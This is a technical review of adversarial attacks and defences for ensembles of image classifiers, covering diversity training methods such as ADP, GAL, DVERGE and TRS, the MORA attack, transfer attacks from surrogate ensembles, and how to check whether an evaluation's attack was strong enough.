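Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted every member to keep choosing the true class, so they encouraged disagreement only about the wrong ones. Their method is called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training. For each member, it removes the true class from the list of probabilities and rescales the remaining entries to a vector of length 1. The ensemble's diversity is then

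D = det(VᵀV),

where each column of V is one member's vector. This is the squared volume that the vectors span. It equals 1 if they are all at right angles and 0 if any two are identical. Training minimises

Σ_i L(p_i, y) − αH(p̄) − β log D,

where H(p̄) is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and α and β set the strength of the two rewards.

The entropy term is necessary because D depends only on how a member divides probability among the wrong classes, not on their total. Pang and colleagues prove that without this term, the ideal members assign all the probability to the true class. Adding it shifts some of that probability to the wrong classes, with a separate group for each member. For three members, ten classes and the experiments' setting of α = 2, the formula gives the true class a probability of about 0.59. Each member spreads the remaining 0.41 over its own three wrong classes.

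Pang and colleagues reported that ADP raised the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under PGD at a radius of 0.01 from 23.4% to 48.4%. It did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. But the ADP terms only shape predictions at the training images, so they do not directly control how those predictions change when an attacker alters an image.

### What a better tuned attack did to ADP

Tramèr and colleagues found several odd results in the original evaluation. At a radius of 0.02, the lowest accuracy under the iterated l-infinity attacks was 30.4% for ADP and 27.8% for an adversarially trained ensemble, although adversarial training is usually the much stronger defence. PGD also tended to be weaker than the same attack without a random start. The evaluation included many attacks, but three of the main ones were close variants of PGD that took only ten steps of ε/10, which left little room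 to correct earlier steps.

Tramèr and colleagues downloaded the trained ensemble and improved the attack in stages, keeping the radius at 0.01:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Boundary attack added | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

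Most of the drop came from taking more and longer steps. The boundary attack caused the rest by searching in the opposite direction. It starts from a misclassified image far outside the ball and moves towards the original image along the boundary between right and wrong answers.

Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in ADP's training loss that should hide gradients, but Yang and colleagues later found a hint that PGD was getting stuck. At a radius of 0.02, an eight-member ADP ensemble kept 4.9% accuracy under PGD computed on the ensemble itself but only 0.4% under perturbations computed on other ensembles, even though an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it.

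Two other ensemble defences failed in the same review. One had each network predict a different part of an error-correcting code and chose the class with the closest code word. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at a radius of 0.031. Its implementation applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in a row, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary functions, changed the loss and targeted each wrong class in turn, which cut the accuracy to below 5%.

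The other defence, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that stored their weights and activations at different precisions. PGD on the average of the three probability vectors reduced accuracy to 1.5% at an l-infinity radius of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that the average does not match a majority vote, but it was close enough to break this defence.

### GAL: different gradients

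Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised similar gradients directly. Write g_i for the gradient of member i's loss with respect to the input. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

GAL = log Σ_{a<b} exp(cos(g_a, g_b)),

with the sum running over all pairs of members. It is a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine between any two gradients, so training concentrates on the most similar pair. The full training loss is the average of the members' losses plus a multiple of GAL. The networks also need leaky ReLUs, which let a small signal through for negative inputs. Ordinary ReLUs set many gradient entries to zero and leave GAL with little to train on.

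Kariyappa and Qureshi designed GAL for attackers who cannot see the ensemble and have to compute perturbations on other networks, so their tests provide little evidence about an attacker who can compute the gradient of the average. Yang and colleagues tested GAL against such an attacker, using PGD at a radius of 0.01, and accuracy was 9.3% with three members and 38.8% with eight. In the three-member ensemble, more than 80% of the successful perturbations transferred between two of the members.

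### DVERGE: different weaknesses

Yang and colleagues tried to separate the members' weaknesses themselves instead of their gradients at a single point. DVERGE starts from separately trained networks and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose two training images, such as a ship and a frog.
2. Alter the ship slightly until a hidden layer of one member responds almost as it does to the frog. The picture still looks like a ship, but that member tends to classify it as a frog.
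3. Train the other members to classify the altered picture as a ship.
4. Do the same with each of the other members in turn.

The altered picture contains a pattern that one member associates with frogs and that people do not notice. The other members learn to ignore that pattern but can still rely on other fragile patterns, so the ensemble keeps most of its accuracy on unaltered images.

The table shows the accuracy of eight-member ensembles on CIFAR-10. The attack was PGD on the full ensemble, with 50 steps and five random starts.

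| Training method | Unaltered | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 94.4% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 12.7% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 38.8% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 56.5% | 26.3% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 48.9% |

DVERGE was the best of the diversity methods at every radius, but it lost most of its accuracy at radii well below the usual 8/255. This fits the estimate above that disagreement increases the tolerable radius by a small factor.

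Low transfer between members is not enough to make the average resist attack. In three-member ensembles at a radius of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one DVERGE member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. Yet PGD on the average left the same DVERGE configuration with 2.2% accuracy. The transfer test uses perturbations computed on one member alone, but an attacker who computes a perturbation on the average can find one that works against all three members together.

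Yang and colleagues expected this weakness, since DVERGE spreads vulnerabilities among the members without removing them. It also didn't fully separate them in some larger ensembles. When they trained five members with a larger limit on how much the pictures could be altered, 79% of the perturbations that fooled one member also fooled another.

### TRS: different gradients and smaller slopes

Two networks can have perpendicular gradients at an image even though their decision boundaries lie close together a short distance away. *TRS* (2021) therefore combines a penalty on similar gradients with a penalty on steep losses.

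Its theory bounds the chance that a perturbation aimed at a chosen class fools both of two networks. For a small Euclidean radius ε, this chance is at most

(ξ_1 + ξ_2) / [ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²].

Here ξ_1 and ξ_2 are the networks' average losses on unaltered images, and ℓ is the smallest loss either network assigns to the attacker's chosen class. B is the maximum gradient length, S is the highest cosine between the two networks' gradients, and β limits how fast the gradients can change with the input.

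The formula suggests that gradient direction matters less than gradient size. If S falls from 1 to 0, meaning that identical gradient directions become perpendicular, the factor in round brackets falls only from 2 to about 1.71. Halving B halves the whole term. However, the bound may be loose, and it applies to a pair of networks, not to the average of an ensemble.

For each pair of members a and b, the training penalty is

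λ_1 |cos(g_a, g_b)| + λ_2 max (‖g_a(x′)‖₂ + ‖g_b(x′)‖₂),

where λ_1 and λ_2 are weights and x′ ranges over a small l-infinity ball around the training image. Each training step uses PGD to look for the point in the ball where the gradients are longest. The absolute value makes right angles the target, because members with opposite gradients would tend to contradict each other.

*TRS* also tested weaker versions of the penalty on CIFAR-10, using 50-step PGD at a radius of 0.01:

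| Penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Similar gradients only | 0.0% |
| Similar gradients, and long gradients at the original image | 15.7% |
| Similar gradients, and long gradients anywhere in the ball | 50.5% |

DVERGE scored 37.1% in the same test. Making the gradients disagree gave no measurable protection by itself. Testing only with FGSM would not have revealed this, because the first version still had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at twice the radius.

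### MORA: weighting the members differently

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) argued in *MORA* that standard attacks overestimate the robustness of all four defences. One reason is that softmax outputs saturate, so a confident member's gradient almost disappears. Another is that diversity training makes the members' gradients partly cancel when the attacker adds them.

MORA weights each member by how much a change in that member's prediction would change the ensemble's answer. A member that is already wrong gets a weight of zero, so the attack stops targeting it. With two classes, the other weights are proportional to p(1 − p), the factor that appears in the gradient of the averaged probability. MORA applies the weights to the members' logits instead of their probabilities, which reduces the effect of saturation. It then combines this weighted sum with the ensemble's own output and searches with momentum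 and shrinking steps, much as APGD does.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at a radius of 0.01 for ensembles that average probabilities. The "reported" column contains figures from the papers that proposed the defenses or Yu, Gao and Xu's reproductions of them.

| Ensemble | Reported | PGD | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 29.12% | 5.98% | 0.34% |
| ADP, 8 members | 20.20% | 9.22% | 1.32% |
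| GAL, 8 members | 56.31% | 53.39% | 27.44% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 47.42% | 44.49% | 25.26% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 59.63% | 59.13% | 55.57% |
| TRS, 8 members | 23.64% | 18.02% | 15.64% |

The MORA column comes from a version that targets each wrong class in turn and takes up to about 1,400 steps, whereas PGD took 500. The extra steps explain little of the difference, because with 500 steps MORA still reduced accuracy to 0.59% for the three-member ADP ensemble and 28.71% for the eight-member GAL ensemble. A version of MORA without the weights started faster but stalled after about ten steps, so the weighting seems to help.

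DVERGE with eight members is the exception. MORA lowered its accuracy by only about four points, which suggests that its protection at this small radius is real. But at a radius of 0.02, still below 8/255, Yu, Gao and Xu found that most of the diversity-trained ensembles had an accuracy at or near zero.

The TRS row is weak evidence about the original method. No trained TRS models were available, so Yu, Gao and Xu trained their own with the published code. Their eight-member ensemble correctly classified only 73% of unaltered images. Its accuracy under PGD was 18%, far below the 50.5% reported in *TRS*, which suggests that the training differed as well as the attack.

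### Probabilities, logits or votes

Yu, Gao and Xu also changed how the ensembles combined their members' outputs. These are the accuracies of eight-member ensembles under MORA at a radius of 0.01:

| Training method | Averaged probabilities | Averaged logits | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 1.32% | 1.93% | 1.65% |
| GAL | 27.44% | 30.66% | 20.16% |
| DVERGE | 55.57% | 60.49% | 46.10% |
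| TRS | 15.64% | 18.17% | 10.69% |

Averaging logits did best in all four cases, although these defences all originally averaged probabilities. With three members, however, averaging logits was the worst choice for ADP and GAL, though all of those scores were below 1%.

Averaging logits also often made the ensembles easier to evaluate. With averaged logits, three-member DVERGE kept 37.99% accuracy under PGD and 36.84% under MORA. With averaged probabilities, it kept 44.49% under PGD but only 25.26% under MORA, so an evaluator who used only PGD would have wrongly concluded that averaging probabilities was more robust.

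Majority voting did worst for three of the four methods, even though the attacker has to fool at least half of the members. Each vote counts equally regardless of confidence, so an attack can succeed by pushing several members just past their decision boundaries.

When an ensemble averages probabilities or logits, an attacker can succeed by fooling a minority of its members. Yu, Gao and Xu found successful perturbations that fooled only three of eight members when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two when it averaged logits.

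These results undermine part of the case for diversity training. Keeping a perturbation from fooling most members does not protect their average, because a few confident mistakes can be enough to make it wrong.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the networks throughout training and teaches them to classify the altered images correctly. For an ensemble, the designer can compute one perturbation against the average, or a separate perturbation against each member. Write L_i for member i's loss. Then

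max_δ L(p̄(x + δ), y) ≤ max_δ (1/M) Σ_i L_i(x + δ) ≤ (1/M) Σ_i max_δ L_i(x + δ).

The first inequality follows from Jensen's inequality. The second holds because the right-hand side allows a different perturbation for each member. So training every member against its own worst perturbation also limits the loss from any attack on the average. This is stricter than necessary, since an attacker has to use the same perturbation for all members. Training against the average matches the attack more closely and lets the members compensate for one another's mistakes.

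Yang and colleagues attacked the whole ensemble in ordinary adversarial training, but attacked each member separately when they combined adversarial training with DVERGE. They report that each choice gave the best robustness in its own setting, so neither is better in general.

The main drawback of adversarial training is computing time. Ten PGD steps before each weight update require about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. On a single GPU, Yang and colleagues trained three members in 1 hour without a defence, 2 hours with ADP, 7.5 with GAL, 10.5 with DVERGE and 11.5 with adversarial training, so DVERGE saved little time compared with adversarial training. Pang and colleagues measured an increase of only about 10% for ADP.

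Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs. For an ensemble of eight members, this accuracy fell from 94.4% to 79.4%. Under PGD at 0.03, the ensemble kept 48.9% accuracy, compared with 10.7% for the best diversity method. The robustness seems to come from the training rather than the averaging, because three adversarially trained members already reached 48.2%.

### Larger ensembles that were less robust

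Combining DVERGE with adversarial training recovered some of the lost accuracy on unaltered images, but larger ensembles became easier to attack. Yu, Gao and Xu tested these ensembles at a radius of 0.03, again averaging probabilities:

| Members | Unaltered | PGD | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.78% | 44.85% | 42.65% |
| 5 | 86.09% | 42.40% | 40.75% |
| 8 | 86.69% | 40.58% | 39.35% |

They concluded that larger ensembles can harm robustness. But Yang and colleagues had seen the same trend and offered a more specific explanation. The DVERGE part of the training loss sums terms from all the other members, so it grows with the size of the ensemble, while the adversarial part does not. Training a larger ensemble therefore emphasizes diversity more and resistance to attack less. When Yang and colleagues halved the weight of the DVERGE part for an eight-member ensemble, robustness at larger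 radii improved and accuracy on unaltered images fell.

This explanation also fits the ensembles that used only adversarial training, whose robustness did not fall as networks were added. The trend in the table is better evidence of a trade-off between diversity and adversarial training than of a general problem with large ensembles.

In this table, MORA left accuracy only one or two points lower than PGD did. The gap is much smaller than for most of the ensembles trained for diversity alone, which makes the figures for adversarially trained ensembles more believable. PGD was still much weaker than MORA against a majority vote, leaving the three-member ensemble with 55.35% accuracy when MORA left 38.24%.

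Pang and colleagues also combined ADP with adversarial training and reported that this raised accuracy under PGD at 0.02 from 32.8% to 36.2%. Their attack used the same ten short steps that had made ADP alone look strong, so the small gain is unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues warn that many such combinations are less robust than adversarial training alone.

### Adversarial training for Bayesian networks

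*Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies adversarial training to a Bayesian neural network. Standard variational inference fits a distribution over weights by maximising the average log-likelihood of the training labels, minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Adv-BNN keeps the penalty but replaces each training image with an altered one, chosen to minimise the label's average log-likelihood across the sampled networks.

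Liu and colleagues found these altered images with the same attack, using one network per step, that proved too weak to test the defence. Zimmermann therefore retrained Adv-BNN on STL-10 with gradients averaged over several networks. Its accuracy under the stronger attack rose from 30.3% to 31.2% at a radius of 0.035, and from 8.6% to 13.4% at 0.07.

This put the retrained Bayesian network 0.6 and 2.6 points ahead of the ordinary network with adversarial training. Zimmermann cautions that such a small lead may come from the choice of training settings. The retraining also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 59.9% to 53.2%, slightly below the ordinary network's 53.9%. The original Adv-BNN's higher accuracy may therefore have come partly from training against a weaker attack.

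The choice of attack still mattered after retraining. At a radius of 0.07, the one-network attack left the retrained model with 31.2% accuracy, while the attack using averaged gradients left it with 13.4%.

### Defences since 2024

More recent methods often combine diversity with some form of adversarial training. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes one approach that trains an ensemble against a variety of publicly available models, and another that saves time by using faster but weaker attacks and encouraging diversity in the networks' internal representations. Both approaches could leave the ensemble vulnerable, because perturbations from other models or weak attacks may not include the ones that harm it most. *LOTOS* (2024) trains ensembles with layer-wise orthogonalisation, which extends the idea of orthogonality from gradients to layers.

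*CARE* (2024), a study of ensembles for computer security, found that adaptive attacks easily defeat simple ensemble defences. It proposes adversarial training with ensemble weights chosen by Bayesian optimisation, and reports that the resulting ensemble resists both adaptive attacks that combine several methods and adaptive attacks that transfer perturbations from an ensemble. Transferred perturbations are usually weaker than those computed on the defended average, so resisting them does not establish white-box robustness.

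E-SMAD, a 2026 defence, averages the logits of several student networks, the combination rule that did best in most of MORA's tests. The same tests suggest that an attacker may need to fool only a quarter of the students.

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence, takes its members from the layers of a single network and combines many views of each image. It still lost most of its reported robustness under the corrected attack described earlier. Its members share most of their weights, so this result does not rule out more robust ensembles of separate networks.

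## Do perturbations computed on an average fool networks outside it?

Perturbations computed on an average of several networks often fool networks outside it. Dong and colleagues attacked the average of three networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a radius of 16/255, the perturbations also fooled a fourth network on 70% to 88% of the images.

A perturbation transfers when it fools a network that was not used to compute it. Transfer matters most to an attacker who cannot compute the gradients of the target, the network under attack. Such an attacker computes the perturbation on other networks, called surrogates, and gives the altered image to the target.

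### Transfer as generalisation

Dong and colleagues compare finding a perturbation to training a network. Training fits the weights to some images and hopes that they work on new images. The attacker fits δ to some networks and hopes that it works on a new network. The surrogates are the training data and the target is the test data. In symbols, the attacker raises

F̂(δ) = (1/M) Σ_i L(p_i(x + δ), y)

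but wants a high value of

F(δ) = E_f[L(f(x + δ), y)],

where f is a network that the attacker has not seen. These are averages of the losses, which suit the task because the target makes its prediction alone.

A simple model shows why averaging helps. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part that all networks share and a part of its own, and that the separate parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared one. If the cosine between any two networks' gradients is ρ, the cosine between the average of M gradients and the gradient of an unseen network is

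ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

For ρ = 0.1, this is 0.10 with one surrogate, 0.18 with four, 0.25 with 16 and 0.30 with 64. It can never exceed √ρ, or about 0.32, because averaging shrinks the parts specific to each surrogate but gives no information about the part specific to the target.

Attacks on a single surrogate show signs of overfitting. Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 at 16/255 and tested the images on Inception v4. FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of the images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. Taking ten smaller steps without momentum raised the rate on Inception v3 to 100% but lowered it on Inception v4 to 22.8%. With momentum, the rates were 100% on Inception v3 and 48.8% on Inception v4.

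Direction may not explain all of this. Dong and colleagues point out that momentum also increases the perturbation's Euclidean norm, which may itself help transfer.

Later attacks use other ideas from training. Networks whose weights lie in flat regions of the loss tend to generalise better, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues look for perturbations that also lie in flat regions (*Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, 2025).

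### Four surrogates and a held-out network

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced the attack on an average of surrogates. They used five ImageNet networks and 100 images that all five classified correctly. In each test they attacked four of the networks and held out the fifth. Their objective was the loss of the averaged probabilities, but in practice they computed a separate update for each network and added the four updates together.

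| Held-out network | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Share labelled as the chosen class, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 1% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 6% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 5% | 11% |

Perturbations computed on a single network left the others with 5% to 39% accuracy, even though these perturbations were larger than those computed on the average. Averaging made more difference to targeted attacks, because perturbations computed on a single network made another network choose the intended class at most 4% of the time.

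The perturbations were large by current standards. Liu and colleagues measured a root mean square change of about 17 brightness steps out of 255 for the untargeted attack on the average and about 30 for the targeted one. No perturbation in an l-infinity ball of radius 16/255 can change an image that much.

The targeted attack did not always succeed on the individual surrogates either, because it only has to change their average prediction. Individual surrogates classified 63% to 99% of the images as the intended class.

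Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost orthogonal, which makes the transfer surprising. They suggest that the networks' decision boundaries lie close together even where their gradients point in different directions, and show this for one image in a two-dimensional slice of the input space. Gradients can also be similar even when their cosine is near zero. In an image with 150,000 input values, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so even 0.05 would be far more than chance.

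They also sent the targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image classifier with unknown training data and different labels. They subjectively judged its labels irrelevant for 76% of the images made with four surrogates and 57% of those made with VGG-16 alone.

### Averaging logits, probabilities or losses

Dong and colleagues repeated the held-out test with 1,000 images, four networks and a fixed radius of 16/255. They took ten steps with momentum and compared three ways of combining the surrogates. The table gives the share of images that fooled the held-out network. The second column gives the best result from any single surrogate.

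| Held-out network | Best single surrogate | Averaged losses | Averaged probabilities | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.8% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 62.1% | 72.5% | 77.4% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.9% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6% | 65.2% | 67.0% | 69.6% |

Averaging the logits of three surrogates raised transfer success by 18 to 22 points over the best single surrogate. Averaging logits beat averaging losses by only 4 to 9 points. It was also the strongest attack on the surrogates in three of the four cases, so part of its advantage may come from a better search for perturbations.

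Using more surrogates also reduced the overfitting. With one surrogate, perturbations computed in ten steps without momentum transferred worse than FGSM perturbations in ten of twelve pairs of networks. With three surrogates and averaged logits, the ten-step perturbations transferred better than FGSM's in all four cases, by 8 to 26 points. This fits the analogy with training, where fitting the data closely does less harm when there is more of it.

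### Variance reduction and reweighting

Plain averaging gives every surrogate the same weight at every step. The SVRE attack, from *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, keeps the averaged objective but takes inner steps on one random surrogate at a time, correcting each gradient towards the full average. At 16/255 with momentum, this raised average success on held-out networks from 84.1% to 93.6%.

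SVRE computes nine times as many gradients as plain averaging with the same number of outer steps. Giving plain averaging more steps gradually made its perturbations transfer worse, so extra computation alone does not explain SVRE's gain.

Tang, Wang and colleagues, in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, argue that SVRE suppresses differences between surrogates that could help against unfamiliar architectures. Their attack, SMER, also steps on one surrogate at a time but leaves its gradient uncorrected. It gives each surrogate i a weight ω_i and combines two terms:

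L(ω_i z_i, y) + log L(Σ_j ω_j z_j, y)

Here L is the cross-entropy loss computed from logits, and z_i are the logits of the surrogate chosen for that step. The first term moves the image and the second adjusts the weights. Increasing the second term tends to shift weight towards surrogates that are already wrong. MORA, which attacks a known ensemble, ignores such members.

Using momentum and four convolutional surrogates, SMER fooled three adversarially trained networks on 62.1% of images on average, compared with 54.2% for SVRE and 44.0% for equal averaging. Against three vision transformers designed to be robust, the averages were 64.6% for SMER, 60.4% for SVRE and 52.9% for equal averaging.

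A recent benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), did not reproduce these gains. It ran the attacks under one protocol, with four convolutional surrogates, ten steps and a radius of 16/255. Its published averages include the surrogates, but the averages below cover only the targets outside the ensemble.

| Attack | Four vision transformers | Five defences |
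|---|---|---|
| Equal averaging | 54% | 50% |
| SVRE | 54% | 49% |
| SMER | 55% | 49% |
| AdaEA (adaptive weights) | 54% | 51% |
| CWA (seeks weaknesses common to all surrogates) | 40% | 46% |
| Ghost (dropout variants of the surrogates) | 25% | 34% |
| MBA (samples from a Bayesian posterior) | 71% | 57% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that equal weighting is suboptimal, but in their table the reweighted and variance-reduced attacks do only slightly better than equal weighting, or worse. MBA clearly performs best. It fine-tunes the surrogates to obtain an approximate posterior over their weights, then attacks the average loss of several networks sampled from it. Posterior samples can therefore make good surrogates for networks outside the posterior, but the comparison does not separate the effect of sampling from that of fine-tuning or of having more networks.

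Results like these also depend on which surrogates the attacker picks. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, changing the surrogate can by itself produce high success rates under the usual lenient protocol. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested nine attacks on 68 defended CIFAR-10 models and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's white-box robustness and how well its perturbations transferred.

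### What theory says about number and diversity

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, define the transferability error as the expected loss that the attacker misses by fitting δ to the surrogates instead of to all possible networks. Let δ̂ maximise F̂ and let δ* maximise F. The error is then

F(δ*) − F(δ̂) = [F(δ*) − F̂(δ*)] + [F̂(δ*) − F̂(δ̂)] + [F̂(δ̂) − F(δ̂)].

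The middle bracket cannot be positive, because δ̂ is the best perturbation for the surrogates, so the error is at most twice the largest gap between F and F̂ in the ball.

Yao and colleagues bound that gap by the sum of two terms. The first measures how flexibly the surrogates' losses can vary over the inputs, and for simple fully connected networks it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M. The second also contains a factor of 1/√M but grows with the statistical dependence between the surrogates' weights. Quadrupling the number of surrogates would halve the bound if the dependence stayed the same. Adding near-copies of one network does little to lower the bound, because their weights are strongly dependent.

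The theorem uses a Euclidean ball and assumes that the target comes from the same distribution as the surrogates. It also bounds only how far transfer falls short of the best possible, and even the best possible transfer may be poor if the networks share few weaknesses.

For squared loss, they also split the expected loss exactly:

E_f[(f − y)²] = (f̄ − y)² + Var(f),

where f̄ is the mean prediction. The attacker gains when the mean is far from the truth and when the networks disagree. In experiments with up to 18 small networks attacking a larger one, success rose with the number of surrogates on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-10 the variance was about 100 times smaller than the other term, so disagreement in this sense contributed almost nothing.

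### Where the gains level off

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 ImageNet surrogates with different architectures. They ran targeted attacks at 8/255 on 100 images, with 40 steps of a method based on CWA, and tested seven other classifiers. Success grew roughly as

success rate = α log M + C,

so each doubling of M added about the same number of percentage points. The slope α depended on the target's architecture. The mean squared errors of the fit correspond to typical misses of five or six points, so the formula describes a trend rather than a precise law.

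The success rate can't grow past 100%, and untargeted attacks get close to that limit quickly. The researchers had to reduce the radius to 2/255 to see any trend in untargeted attacks. At the usual radii, an attacker who wants any wrong answer from an undefended network therefore gains little from using dozens of surrogates, while one who wants a particular wrong answer gains more.

*Scaling Laws* reports that adding surrogates, up to 30, raised the success of plain averaging, but less than that of SVRE or CWA. As networks were added, their gradients increasingly cancelled and the averaged gradient shrank towards zero. The shrinkage alone need not stop an attack that takes signed steps. The more likely problem is that the small component the gradients share is hard to distinguish from what remains of the components specific to each surrogate.

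An attacker who can also query the target needs fewer surrogates. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) uses the target's output on each query to adjust the weight given to each surrogate, so the attack does not rely on transfer alone. Success rose as the ensemble grew from 4 to 10 to 20 networks, and with 20 the targeted attack almost always succeeded within 50 queries.

### Ensemble adversarial training

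Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, turned transfer into a defence. Despite its name, the method produces a single network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the procedure:

1. Train several other networks in the ordinary way.
2. Use FGSM to compute perturbations of the training images on each of them.
3. Add the altered images to the training set of the network to be defended.

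Because FGSM perturbations transfer well, these images are likely to fool the new network too, so they can substitute for its own worst cases. The new network also cannot weaken them by distorting its own loss, as can happen when a network trains on its own FGSM images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* adds that the method needs less computation per batch than standard adversarial training, but converges more slowly and gives slightly lower accuracy. A random step followed by FGSM can still fool a network trained this way.

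The defence worked well against the transfer attacks of its time. In Dong and colleagues' tests at 16/255, perturbations computed with momentum on one ordinary network fooled three networks trained this way on 8% to 26% of images. Attacking six surrogates at once raised this to between 23% and 40%, though two of the six were trained the same way as the target.

### What a failed transfer attack shows

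Every perturbation that transfers is an adversarial example for the target. If the perturbations found on the surrogates fail to transfer, others in the same ball may still fool the target, and an attacker with access to the target's gradients can search for them directly.

A weak attack can make the same three networks look more robust than they are. The SVRE paper attacked them at 16/255 using only four ordinary surrogates. Equal averaging without momentum fooled them on 22.4% of images, which would suggest a robust accuracy of about 78%. Adding SVRE, momentum and random changes to the input raised the success rate to 97.4%, which lowers that estimate to less than 3%. Both attacks used the same targets and radius, and neither used the targets' gradients.

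*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) notes that some defences resist transferred perturbations but not white-box attacks. The DVERGE ensembles discussed earlier show a similar gap. Measuring an averaged prediction's white-box robustness therefore requires attacking that average itself.

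## How can one tell whether the search came close to the true maximum?

A perturbation that makes the averaged prediction wrong proves that the ensemble can be fooled on that image, but failing to find one doesn't prove the ensemble is robust there, because the search may have stalled. Evaluators can check for signs of stalling, and for some models they can also compute an upper bound on how much any perturbation in the ball could increase the loss.

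### Symptoms of a weak search

Feng and colleagues made seven recommendations for testing Bayesian networks, based on errors they had found in earlier studies. Three address mistakes described earlier: averaging the wrong quantity, applying the softmax twice, and leaving normalisation layers in training mode. The other four are to monitor the gradients, to enlarge the radius and attack fixed networks if the model still withstands the attack, to try the AutoAttack suite if PGD fails, and to design the attack around how the model uses its predictions.

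Comparing attacks with one another takes almost no extra effort. PGD should lower accuracy more than FGSM, and both should lower it more than random signs, which use no information about the networks. If random signs cause a misclassification on an image where PGD failed, as happened in the 2020 tests of Bayesian networks, then PGD missed a successful perturbation inside the l-infinity ball.

Enlarging the radius tests the attack on a problem with a known answer. At ε = 0.5, every image can be turned into the same grey, so with ten equally common classes the true robust accuracy is at most 10%. An attack that leaves accuracy at 60% is clearly failing. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the attack works at a small radius, because large steps may carry it past a flat region near the original image where it would get stuck at a small radius.

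Results should also barely change with more steps, more restarts or more sampled networks. But they can be stable and still wrong, because if PGD is caught in a cycle, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, it gives the same answer after a thousand steps as after ten. So the evaluator also needs to vary the step size and the loss.

Gradients that are exactly zero usually point to a numerical problem. Croce and Hein found that almost all gradient entries were zero for one defended CIFAR-10 network, which made PGD ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. With an averaged prediction, it is safer to count zeros for each member separately, because the summed gradient can have few zeros even when one saturated member contributes nothing to it.

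For a Bayesian network, the evaluator should also draw some members once and attack them as a fixed ensemble. If this attack easily fools the fixed set but an attack that keeps drawing new members fails, gradient noise may be protecting the model. Testing the fixed-set perturbations on new members then shows whether they also fool the rest of the posterior or only the networks in the set.

### AutoAttack

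Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a suite that runs without any tuning:

1. APGD with cross-entropy makes one untargeted run of 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss makes nine runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, using the gradients of the logits and the same nine targets.
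4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the suite fail. On 48 of 49 deterministic models, the suite gave a lower robust accuracy than the defence's paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 for eight.

The attacks fail on different models, as these examples show:

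| Network | ε | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 8/255 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, another defence | 8/255 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, a third defence | 0.031 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, one defence | 0.3 | 99.10% | 94.16% | 95.26% | 90.86% | 90.85% |

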